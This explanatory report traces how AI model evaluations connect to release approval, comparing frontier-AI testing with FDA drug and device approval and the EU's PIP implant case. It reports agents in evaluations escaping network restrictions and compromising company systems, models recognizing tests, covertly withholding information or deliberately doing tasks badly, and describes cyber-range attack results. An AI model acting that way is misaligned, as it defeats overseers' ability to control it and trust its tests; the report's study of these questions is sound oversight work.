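# From AI evaluations to release approval and oversight after release

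## What connects a test result to a release decision

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release, and several governments now do too. The tests focus on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, though laws and company policies define the term differently. Testers look for abilities such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make biological weapons. Testing a model does not mean that the results determine its release. In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. The arrangements for AI models are newer and mostly private. Much of the testing still took place inside the developers in November 2026, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. When the International AI Safety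 Report, a review of the science, appeared earlier that year, only a limited number of jurisdictions had begun to put risk-management requirements into law, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*.

Suppose a company builds a model called Heron. Before release, the company's security team gives Heron twenty attempts to break into a mock corporate network, and it succeeds in seven. This exercise is an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, limiting who gets access, and securing it against theft.

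For the seven successes to have any bearing on Heron's release, five links have to hold:

- a result that somebody has recorded and reported
- a rule saying what the result means
- a body that must decide
- a power to enforce the decision
- a duty to revisit it

We can't tell from the number alone whether seven out of twenty is a lot. Kumari gives an example from Anthropic, one of the large developers, in which a good score is misleading. A model that refuses every question about suicide does well on a test of refusal rates, but a person in distress may need an empathetic answer and a pointer to human help. Somebody therefore has to decide what a score means, preferably before seeing it. Heron's company had written down that five or more successes cross a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer or authority must take a specified action. In this case,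 the company must hold the release until new safeguards have stopped the attack in a repeat test.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, found that some developers withhold a model or halt development when it crosses a threshold, while others attach safety and security measures to each level and continue once those are in place. The same seven successes could therefore stop Heron at one company and only require an extra filter at another. (In US aviation, the review notes, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, rather than the companies.) A score of four would be hard to interpret, because Heron might be weaker than feared or the testers might not have got the best out of it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to build in a safety margin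 for such uncertainty, but the review reports that company thresholds often lack one. How to combine results is also unsettled, for instance whether one unacceptable risk should rule out a model that passes on everything else.

Heron's result then goes to a release committee, and the company's rules forbid a launch until the committee has ruled. This is an approval step, a point at which work or release may not continue until a named body has decided on stated evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a similar written policy from Amazon. The testing team must report any result above a threshold to the senior vice president for model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership must approve the mitigations before deployment, and it reviews the tests of the safeguards as part of a "go/no-go decision." The path from result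 to decision is clear, but it stays entirely inside the company that stands to gain from the launch.

Such a committee might read a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Heron would have to argue roughly that the filters catch nearly all intrusion requests, that staff can cut off an abusive account within an hour, and that the remaining risk is tolerable for paying customers with verified identities. A safety case can't rule out risks that nobody has thought of, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that it may create a false sense of safety where hazards are hard to model. A system card, by contrast, is a developer's report on a model's evaluations and safeguards, usually written for the public and usually published at launch, after the release decision has been made.

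Suppose the committee refuses and the head of sales wants to launch on Tuesday anyway. At Heron's company the engineers cannot switch the public service over without the committee's authorization, so the refusal holds. An outside body would need some equivalent, in a statute or a contract. Having the power is still no guarantee of using it. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, recall the Swiss financial supervisor FINMA, which had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse, used many of them and voiced concerns for years. It never used the strongest one, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. (FINMA itself said afterwards that its toolkit also needed strengthening.)

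Suppose the committee approves Heron with the new safeguards. Two months later somebody publishes software that lets Heron work on a task for days, and seven successes might become fifteen. Unless the committee has a duty to revisit its approval, the approval will rest on a measurement that no longer describes what customers are using. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) compare AI with medicines, whose unexpected side effects and unplanned uses are nearly impossible to anticipate before sale, and conclude that monitoring after release has to accompany testing before it. The duty to revisit needs triggers, such as a date, a serious incident or a change to the model. It also needs consequences, which for Ziosi and colleagues include further safeguards and, if the risk stays unacceptable, recalling a model already on the market.

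### Testing, audit, certification, licensing and approval

Engineers and regulators in other industries separated these five words long ago, but people often use them interchangeably in public arguments about AI models. The definitions of testing, audit and certification below follow ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard vocabulary for checking products against requirements. The definition of approval follows the entry *approval* (2013) in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary. Licensing has its ordinary regulatory meaning.

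| Term | What happens | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Someone determines characteristics of a product by a set procedure | How the product performed under that procedure |
| Audit | Someone gathers information and judges it objectively against requirements fixed beforehand | How far a product, process or company meets those requirements |
| Certification | An independent body issues a statement that a product or organization meets the requirements | What others may take as assured |
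| Licensing | An authority permits a firm or person to carry on an activity | Who may do the work |
| Approval | A body permits the sale or use of a product for stated purposes or under stated conditions | Whether this product may go out |

Only licensing and approval give permission. A certificate may matter a great deal to customers, but ISO/IEC note that the assurance in it provides no contractual or other legal guarantee by itself. A law can make a certificate a condition of approval, which is one reason people confuse the two. A licence covers a firm and an approval covers a product, so the decisions can differ when a regulator accepts a product but distrusts the firm, or the reverse. A bank supervisor who withdraws a licence stops the whole bank, while an authority that refused to approve Heron would leave its maker free to build something else.

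An assessment by an outside consultant may not be independent. Under the ISO/IEC vocabulary, it counts as the company's own ("first-party") activity if the consultant acts on the company's behalf and under its control. A company's own statement that its product meets the requirements is a "declaration", which is about the most a system card could be. The standard's terms "decision" and "withdrawal" don't refer to release. A "decision" is a conclusion that a product has or hasn't met the requirements, and "withdrawal" means that the issuer revokes a product's certificate, though the product might stay on sale.

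### Who holds which decision right

Developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the models and make most release decisions. Private evaluators are companies and nonprofits that test models or check developers' safety claims, generally with the developer's consent. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models and studies their risks. According to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, it also houses the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the providers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

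The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, is industry's main contact in the US government for testing, according to Edwards (2026) in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. By May 2026, five leading US developers had agreed to give CAISI early access to their models.

A decision right is a recognized authority over some part of the process, and it helps to split these rights into six:

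- to run tests, which means getting access to the model, perhaps with its safeguards off
- to advise, so that the deciding body has to hear a view it may then reject
- to approve, with or without conditions
- to refuse
- to order withdrawal of a model already in use
- to hear appeals against any of these decisions

The power to approve a release differs from the power to veto one in what happens when the authority does nothing. If every launch needs approval, a slow or understaffed authority delays them all. If the authority has only a veto, a model can be released unless the authority acts, which gives the developer some reason to hope it is too busy to do so.

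The Heron example could also take place in a country with a national testing institute. Under a voluntary agreement, the company gives the institute the model three weeks before launch. The institute's staff test it without the safeguards, get eleven successes where the company got seven, and send the company a memo raising concerns. The company adds a filter and launches on the planned day. No one has broken a rule, and the institute had the power only to test and advise.

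In a second country, a consumer-safety authority can order any dangerous digital product off the market, but developers don't have to show it a model before release. The authority first hears of Heron when a hospital reports an intrusion. It has no right to run its own tests, so it relies on the hospital's logs and the company's system card when it orders the model withdrawn. The company appeals to a tribunal, which can lift the order but can't examine the model either.

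CAISI's position in May 2026 was close to that of the invented institute. Its agreements covered evaluation before and after release, and developers frequently supplied models with safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI counted more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and described the purpose as sharing information and "driving voluntary product improvements." The center had no permanent legal standing at the time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had finalized a voluntary testing framework in August without publishing it. A government body without formal power over release can still have influence, since a developer that ignored its warning would have a lot to explain after an accident.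 But this influence depends on the developer's caution. The 2026 suspension of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 made it a practical question who can take a model out of use.

Even inside a company, the right to advise can be poorly defined. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Amazon 10 percent on whether it has designated people to advise and challenge management on risk, because its policy lists several reviewers without clearly giving any of them that role. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that, across the industry, different parties hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, with no structure connecting them. In October 2026, they could find no leading developer that had described who outside the company could stop anything.

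### The stages of a model's life

Rosenbacke and colleagues call release the last of potentially hundreds of decisions a company makes. They want records of the earlier decisions that made release inevitable, such as which evaluations the company ran and which incidents it classed as minor.

A large training run can have its own approval step, before any decision about release. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists large training runs, internal deployments and shutdowns as examples of decisions that companies could reserve for humans. The proposal responds to the concern that companies will delegate more of their research to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Human approval adds little if the approvers accept whatever the agents propose, so the paper also proposes that companies explain how approvers form their own judgment.

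Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. The most advanced systems are often used this way first. Ziosi and colleagues report that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal deployment than about how they decide on public releases, and some researchers suspect that companies largely lack internal rules for it. A model can cause harm outside the company before its release, and an approval step only at public release would come too late to prevent that. Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing a UN scientific panel, report that between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

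In staged access, a developer releases a model to a few vetted users first, then to wider groups as evidence accumulates. Each expansion can require a new approval, but a company can also expand access on planned dates regardless of what early users find. Public release opens the model to anyone who accepts the terms, either as a service on the developer's computers or as a download of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

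After release, a company may retrain Heron, connect it to new tools or loosen a filter that annoyed customers. The old result of seven out of twenty then applies to a version that is no longer in service. Somebody has to decide which changes are big enough to require new tests. If the product team decides, the duty to revisit can shrink to very little even though it formally remains in place.

Retirement ends the model's service, by the company's choice or on an authority's order. The company can turn off a hosted model, but it can't recall published weights, because anyone may have kept a copy. Rosenbacke and colleagues hold that when a decision can't be reversed, control has to operate before the point of no return. For an open model, that point is the day the weights go online.

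## How drugs and medical devices win approval

US law gives the FDA two controls over a new drug, one before human trials and one before sale. A company may start human trials after 30 days unless the FDA objects, but it may not sell the drug until the FDA approves it.

### From the laboratory to human trials

A developer first tests a candidate drug on cells and animals to learn which organs it might damage and what starting dose is low enough to try in people. FDA (2026) clarified in a September rule that developers may use other methods that suit the question, such as computer models and organs-on-chips (small devices that hold living human cells). Developers may still use animals, and the agency did not change its evidentiary standards.

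The company responsible for the drug, known as the sponsor, then files an investigational new drug application containing the laboratory results, a description of the manufacturing and the plan for the first trial. FDA reviewers have 30 days to assess it. If they conclude that the trial would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk, they impose a clinical hold, and the sponsor may not begin until it has dealt with their objections. If they don't respond within the 30 days, the trial may start, provided an ethics committee called an institutional review board has also approved it.

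FDA wants this stage to go faster. Its *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) describes a proposed pilot in which sponsors would prepare applications with academic medical centers or research contractors and submit them in parts, partly to reduce the number of holds. The agency also thinks some companies submit more manufacturing data than a first trial needs and could save 6 to 12 months by submitting only what is needed.

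Human trials usually run in three phases. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to about 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers, to learn how the body handles it and what side effects appear as the dose rises. In phase 2, they give it to up to a few hundred patients to choose a dose and get a first idea of whether it works. Phase 3 trials enroll from several hundred to several thousand patients and compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. Regulators call the trials that provide the main evidence for approval "pivotal." *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), an FDA draft guidance from June, advises sponsors to discuss their planned evidence with the agency no later than the end of phase 2.

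### Why trials fix their endpoints in advance

A patient who improves on a new drug might have improved anyway, because the disease eased or because she expected to feel better. Researchers therefore assign patients at random to the drug or to a control treatment, and in a double-blind trial neither the patients nor the investigators know who got which. Poor conduct can spoil a well-designed trial. If many patients can tell from a side effect that they are on the drug, for instance, they may try harder in a trial that measures how far they can walk in six minutes. The FDA gives this as an example of a trial it might not count at all.

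A trial's endpoint is the outcome it measures, such as survival time or the rate of heart attacks. By convention, a drug with no effect has a 2.5 percent chance of passing the statistical test on a single endpoint by luck. If a sponsor measured 20 unrelated endpoints and reported whichever looked best, the chance of at least one lucky pass would be 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40 percent. So the sponsor has to name its primary endpoint and its method of analysis, including how it will handle data from patients who drop out, before it sees the results. (Heron's company set its limit of five successes before the test for much the same reason.) A very large trial can detect even a trivial benefit, so passing the statistical test is not enough. The FDA also judges whether the effect matters to patients, and a small effect on survival may well matter.

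Sponsors fund and run most pivotal trials, usually through contract research organizations and hospital doctors who enroll the patients. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) puts the cost of one such trial at $30 million to $150 million. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) catalogs 6,763 studies linked to novel drugs the FDA approved from 2016 to 2024. Industry sponsored a growing share of these studies, while the number supported by the National Institutes of Health fell. On average, the results took longer to become public than the one year the law allows.

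The company that profits from a drug produces most of the evidence about it, and the FDA checks that evidence in several ways. Applicants hand over data on individual patients, and agency statisticians can rerun the analysis. Inspectors visit some of the hospitals that ran the trials and compare the submitted figures with the original medical records. The agency can throw out a site's data, and it can bar a doctor from future trials for falsifying records. It also looks at all the relevant trials, including those with disappointing results. A sound trial that rules out any meaningful benefit can undermine a positive one, unless there is a compelling explanation for the difference.

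### The application and the decision

The sponsor gathers all this into a marketing application, and the FDA has 60 days to decide whether it is fit to review. In February 2026 the agency refused to review a flu vaccine from Moderna, saying that the control group had not received the best available standard of care, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals*. Moderna's chief executive replied that the company and the agency had agreed on the study before it began. A week later the FDA agreed to review the application, on the basis that Moderna would run another study in older adults after approval.

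Reviews take six to ten months, according to The Independent's *Legal questions swirl around FDA's new expedited drug program*. The six-month target is for drugs that promise a significant improvement in treating a serious condition. For new active ingredients, the review period starts only after the 60-day check. Physicians, statisticians, chemists and other specialists examine the file. These scientists and their immediate supervisors have traditionally made nearly all the decisions, without the involvement of the agency's political appointees.

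In difficult cases the FDA may consult an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts that hears from the sponsor, the agency's reviewers and the public, and then votes. The FDA doesn't have to follow the vote. In November 2020 a panel strongly rejected the evidence for aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, but the FDA approved the drug seven months later.

Proof that a drug works is necessary for approval but does not guarantee it. Reviewers also weigh the benefits against the risks under the conditions of use on the label, and a riskier drug may need a larger and more certain benefit. If they aren't satisfied, the agency sends the sponsor a "complete response letter" that lists the deficiencies. The sponsor can fix them and resubmit, or ask for a hearing.

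Marty Makary, who led the FDA until May 2026, introduced a voucher program under which the agency could approve drugs that serve "U.S. national interests" in as little as a month. The Independent reported that FDA leaders were unsure which officials had the legal authority to approve these drugs, and that some staff working on an anti-obesity pill had heard they could skip certain regulatory steps. The White House had announced vouchers alongside price concessions from drugmakers, which added to fears of political interference. Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor, said that a review of one to two months has no scientific precedent. A health department spokesman said in response that the program prioritizes rigorous scientific review.

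### One pivotal trial or two

Congress introduced the standard of "substantial evidence" in 1962, and the FDA took it to mean two trials, as STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs* recounts. The statute itself requires adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug will have its claimed effect. In 1997 Congress expressly allowed the agency to accept one such trial together with confirmatory evidence. The confirmatory evidence might be a trial of the same drug in a closely related disease, or laboratory evidence of how the drug acts.

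The main argument for requiring two trials is that a useless drug is much less likely to pass both by chance. If each trial gives a useless drug a 2.5 percent chance of passing, then out of 10,000 useless drugs about 250 would pass one trial, but only about 6 would pass two (0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625). Prasad and Makary, both senior FDA officials at the time, accepted this calculation when they announced in February 2026 that one trial would become the default. But they argued that companies no longer test inert substances, and that a second trial adds less than it used to because scientists often know how a modern drug acts and can watch its effects in the body. They also argued that even four trials may give the wrong answer if the control treatment is poor or the endpoint is dubious. They reserved the right to demand a second trial in some cases, such as when a drug's mechanism is unclear.

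A second trial adds more when fewer of the drugs being tested work. If 100 of 1,000 drugs work, and each trial passes 90 percent of working drugs and 2.5 percent of duds, one round of trials passes 90 working drugs and about 23 duds, so a fifth of the apparent successes are false. A second round leaves less than one dud on average, but it also rejects another 9 drugs that work. If 500 of the drugs work, one round passes 450 of them and about 13 duds, so fewer than 3 percent of the apparent successes are false. Prasad and Makary's argument is therefore much stronger for a drug with a well-understood mechanism than for one that is unlikely to work. In its June draft, FDA likewise warns that the usual 2.5 percent limit may be too loose for a single trial of a drug with a low prior chance of working.

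Deva Puranam, an industry adviser, feared that regulators relying on a single pivotal trial would mistake outlier results for breakthroughs, European Pharmaceutical Review reported. A commentator in BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* found the FDA's new policy hard to reconcile with recent rejections in which the agency had asked for more evidence. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former senior officials also disliked how the agency had developed and announced the policy. The policy may change less in practice than the debate suggests, because Kaplan found that the most common number of studies behind an approval had already fallen to one in 2017.

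The FDA's official position is less clear. Both authors left the agency in the spring, and the June draft treats the number of trials as one question among many. A sponsor can rely on one trial if it has strong confirmatory evidence from related trials, or on one "highly persuasive" trial with support from earlier phases. Reviewers may still recommend two. Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance For Drugs* (2026), a legal commentary, finds no explicit one-trial default in the draft. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *FDA issues revised draft guidance on demonstrating substantial evidence of effectiveness* (2026), thinks the agency has shifted its default from two trials to what used to be the exception.

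Kyle Diamantas, Makary's successor as acting commissioner, wrote to a member of Congress that two other journal articles by Prasad and Makary did not set FDA policy, according to BioSpace's *FDA disavows Makary, Prasad’s papers as lawmaker blasts ‘shoot-from-the-hip’ policymaking*. Diamantas has since resigned too, effective December 4, and Sara Brenner will take over as acting commissioner, according to *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026). The draft isn't binding, and even a final version would only be a recommendation. A sponsor that plans to rely on a single trial would do well to ask its reviewers before starting, as the draft advises.

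### Accelerated approval

Some benefits take years to show, so the FDA can approve a drug based on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for how patients feel, function or survive. Tumor size is a common example. If earlier research has validated the surrogate as a predictor of benefit, it can support an ordinary approval. If the surrogate is only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, a drug for a serious condition can get accelerated approval, a program the FDA has had since 1992. The FDA then generally requires a later trial to confirm that patients benefit. Both kinds of approval must meet the legal standard of substantial evidence, but the evidence for accelerated approval may show convincingly that a drug shrinks tumors without showing whether patients live longer.

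Prasad and Makary cite the leukemia drug imatinib as a success for surrogates. The FDA approved it in 2001 because patients' blood counts improved, and national cancer data later showed a dramatic drop in mortality. Aducanumab, which the FDA approved in 2021 because it cleared amyloid plaque from the brain, turned out worse. Biogen abandoned it in 2024 without finishing the confirmatory trial.

A drug can stay on sale after its confirmatory trial fails. Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, won accelerated approval in 2011. Its confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the manufacturer contested the withdrawal, and the drug kept its approval until 2023. A 2022 law lets the FDA require that the confirmatory trial be under way before accelerated approval, and it shortens the procedure for withdrawing a drug that fails.

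### Three routes for medical devices

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers simple products such as bandages, and most of them need no review before sale. Class II covers moderate-risk devices, such as powered wheelchairs and much diagnostic software. Class III covers devices that sustain life or could do serious harm if they failed, such as pacemakers. The three main routes to market differ considerably in what they require. *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares them with those of other countries.

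| Route | Which devices | What the company must show | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly class II | "Substantial equivalence" to a device legally on the market | Laboratory tests and a comparison with the earlier device; clinical data only sometimes |
| De Novo classification | New types with low or moderate risk | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness under the controls for class I or II | Laboratory tests, often with clinical data |
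| Premarket approval | Class III | Reasonable assurance that this device is safe and effective | Clinical studies, plus an inspection of the factory |

In the 510(k) route, named after a section of the device law, a company picks an earlier device, known as the predicate, and shows that its own has the same intended use. If the technology differs, the differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the company must show through tests that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device, and such a chain can run back to products on sale before 1976, when Congress gave the FDA its modern powers over devices. Even if each step is small, the latest device can differ greatly from the last one tried on patients. The FDA says it "clears" these devices and keeps the word "approval" for the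 third route.

A device with no predicate automatically falls into class III, even if its risk is low. Through De Novo classification, the FDA can instead examine the device on its merits, place it in class I or II and set the controls for its type. Competitors can then use it as a predicate, so the first company may have to run a clinical study while later ones mainly have to show that their products are comparable.

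Premarket approval is the closest of the three to drug approval, but the law is more flexible about evidence. Besides controlled trials, it recognizes partly controlled studies and well-documented case histories from qualified experts.

### Notified bodies and the PIP implants

In the European Union, no public agency approves most devices before sale. Manufacturers certify the simplest ones themselves. For riskier devices they need a certificate from a notified body, usually a private company that a national authority has designated and supervises. The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays it. Once it has the certificate, it can put the CE mark on the product and sell it across the EU. (Medicines are different, since public authorities decide on those.)

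Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, sold silicone breast implants under certificates from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body. For years, PIP filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its certified design. TÜV Rheinland audited PIP's quality system and reviewed its paperwork, but it announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the auditors came. The auditors did not test the implants or check the purchase records, which would have shown what PIP was buying. In March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures, French government inspectors uncovered the fraud at the factory. By then, about 300,000 or more women in dozens of countries had received PIP implants. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence in 2013.

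TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it too, and that its job had never been to look for fraud. In 2017 the European Court of Justice partly supported its position, ruling that under the old rules a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a company's business records, but had to act once it had evidence that a device might not comply. A French appeals court still found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. Whether or not TÜV Rheinland was at fault, patients could learn very little from its certificate about what was inside the implants.

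The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which took full effect in May 2021, closed several of these gaps:

- Notified bodies must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years, on top of regular audits, and test samples of the product.
- National authorities and experts from the European Commission jointly assess a notified body before it may certify anything.
- Independent experts give an opinion on the clinical evidence for the riskiest implants, though the notified body may depart from it.
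- Manufacturers need more clinical evidence of their own and can rely less on studies of somebody else's device.

The manufacturer still chooses and pays its notified body. The main complaint since then has been that the system is too slow and burdensome. Zhang and colleagues report worries about its effect on innovation, and the European Parliament called for amendments to ease bottlenecks in a 2024 resolution.

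### The route for AI-enabled devices

Zhang and colleagues report that the FDA had authorized 1,016 medical devices that use AI by October 2024, and that the number authorized each year rose from 6 in 2015 to 223 in 2023. Most of them are for radiology and came through the 510(k) route. No general rule requires a clinical trial for such devices. For example, the developer of a program that looks for strokes on brain scans typically runs it on stored images and compares its answers with those of specialists.

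The evidence behind De Novo authorizations can vary widely, as two early products show. In 2018 the FDA authorized ContaCT, a program that alerts specialists to a possible stroke, after a retrospective study of 300 scans. The same year it authorized IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image, after a study that recruited 900 patients at 10 primary care sites. A missed case is less likely to be caught with IDx-DR because the program gives the screening result itself, while ContaCT sends cases to a specialist who will look at the scan anyway. Later programs of either type could cite these two as predicates.

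*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public record for 903 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorized by August 2024. The record showed a clinical performance study for 505 of them, or 56 percent, and no study for 218. It lacked this information for the other 180. The FDA may have seen clinical data that isn't in the public record, but hospitals deciding whether to buy a device can't see that data. The studies that do exist may be retrospective. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that only 28 percent of devices had undergone prospective testing, in which researchers collect new cases after planning the study.

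Under the EU regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher, so a notified body must assess it. The class is higher if a wrong answer could lead to serious deterioration in health or death. China regulates much of this software more strictly. Zhang and colleagues report that its regulator puts most diagnostic AI in the highest risk class and requires clinical trials. The regulator had approved 126 AI products in that class by December 2024.

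## What evaluation results can and cannot establish

Testers can't test a model's dangerous abilities as directly as researchers can test a drug on patients. For example, they can't have a model attack a real hospital's network to see whether it shuts the hospital down, so they build a test network and infer from the results what would happen at a real hospital.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, which an attacker takes over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

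To get from such a score to a claim about real companies, one needs four premises:

- The test measures the ability that matters for the harm.
- The testers drew out the model's full ability.
- The model behaved in the test as it would in use.
- The test conditions match those of deployment.

A conclusion drawn from a model's success needs less supporting evidence than one drawn from its failure. Mythos Preview finished the range, so it can carry out at least that attack. A failure is ambiguous, as Heron's score of four would have been. Unfortunately, developers have mostly needed to argue from failures. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) observed that developers were largely relying on the claim that their models could not do serious harm even without safeguards.

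### Choosing a task that stands for the harm

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on operational technology, the systems that run industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed it in April after getting stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections. AISI pointed out that this did not necessarily mean the model was weak at attacking industrial systems. By May, a newer checkpoint (a saved version of the same model) had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

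Goemans and colleagues propose starting from the harm and working backward. The developer first writes down who might attack, by what method and against what target. It then picks tasks that require the same skills and must show that they are good proxies, either through expert opinion or by measuring how people of known skill perform on them. One question in their template, for instance, is whether a model would let a technical non-expert perform like a cybersecurity apprentice. A score below the apprentices' is then fairly easy to interpret. For novel attacks, the template relies instead on monitoring after release.

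A proxy can also leave out the person using the model. Weidinger and colleagues cite a count from December 2023 in which fewer than 6 percent of evaluations of generative AI considered how people interact with the system. This matters a great deal in biology, where models beat experts on written questions about laboratory work, but a beginner using a model must still do the physical work, such as keeping cells alive.

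### A biology trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a real laboratory, without human guidance, on five tasks that together modeled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters for dangerous content) off. The other 76 had only the internet.

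The primary endpoint was completing the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) did so, and the difference was not statistically significant. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 percent against 55.3 percent), but this difference wasn't statistically significant either. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

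The study used many of the methods of a drug trial. The researchers registered the primary endpoint before the participants started, an institutional review board approved the protocol, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group each came from. The participants did know their group, because a chatbot has no placebo equivalent.

The trial also had too few events, a common problem in drug trials. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result therefore counts against a very large effect but does not rule out a dangerous one. The researchers also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from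 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the primary endpoint.

The models being tested changed while the trial was running, whereas a drug stays the same molecule throughout its trial and for years afterwards. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, then received GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it. When the paper appeared in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were already out, and Opus 4.6 came out the same month. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case for frontier models. A company deciding on a new model in late 2026 could reuse the method but could not cite the result as evidence that its own model is harmless.

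### Drawing out the full ability

Models sometimes fail a task because they run out of tokens, the small chunks of text they read and write. Testers usually cap how many tokens a model may use in each attempt. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compare this to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. They gave up to 12 models much larger token budgets than usual on seven sets of hard tasks.

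The effect of a larger token budget varied widely. On FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, going from one million tokens to ten million raised scores by about 12 percentage points on average, though the study used only 12 problems and the gain differed greatly between models. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, nearly doubling an already large budget added 0.3 points. Testers therefore can't apply a standard correction to low-budget scores. Newer models also tended to make better use of large budgets, so a tester who keeps the same cap may underestimate each new generation by more than the last.

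AISI caps one series of its cyber tests at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Even with the cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed the cap, the model also solved the sixth every time, so its failure under the cap was due entirely to the token limit.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend plotting scores against budget. If scores are still rising at the largest budget tested, the testers haven't found the model's limit. AISI's curve for Mythos Preview on The Last Ones was still rising at 100 million tokens. A developer can also give the model extra training on the dangerous task and see whether it still fails. *Safety Cases* (2024), an early proposal for how to argue that AI systems are safe, makes this test part of the standard argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous.

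Generous testing can overstate ability too. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if any one of the model's answers was right, and in half of the main runs the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, allowing repeated answers raised the score by about 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. Someone with a hard question in real life has no answer key, but an intruder usually finds out at once whether a break-in has worked, so the generous procedure seems more realistic for cyberattacks.

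### Models that recognize a test

The third premise fails if a model can tell a test from real use and acts differently. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, and OpenAI reported evidence of this in September 2025. They tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in artificial scenarios where the models could act covertly, such as by withholding information from the user or quietly doing a task badly. They then trained the models to reason from written rules against such conduct, and o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent.

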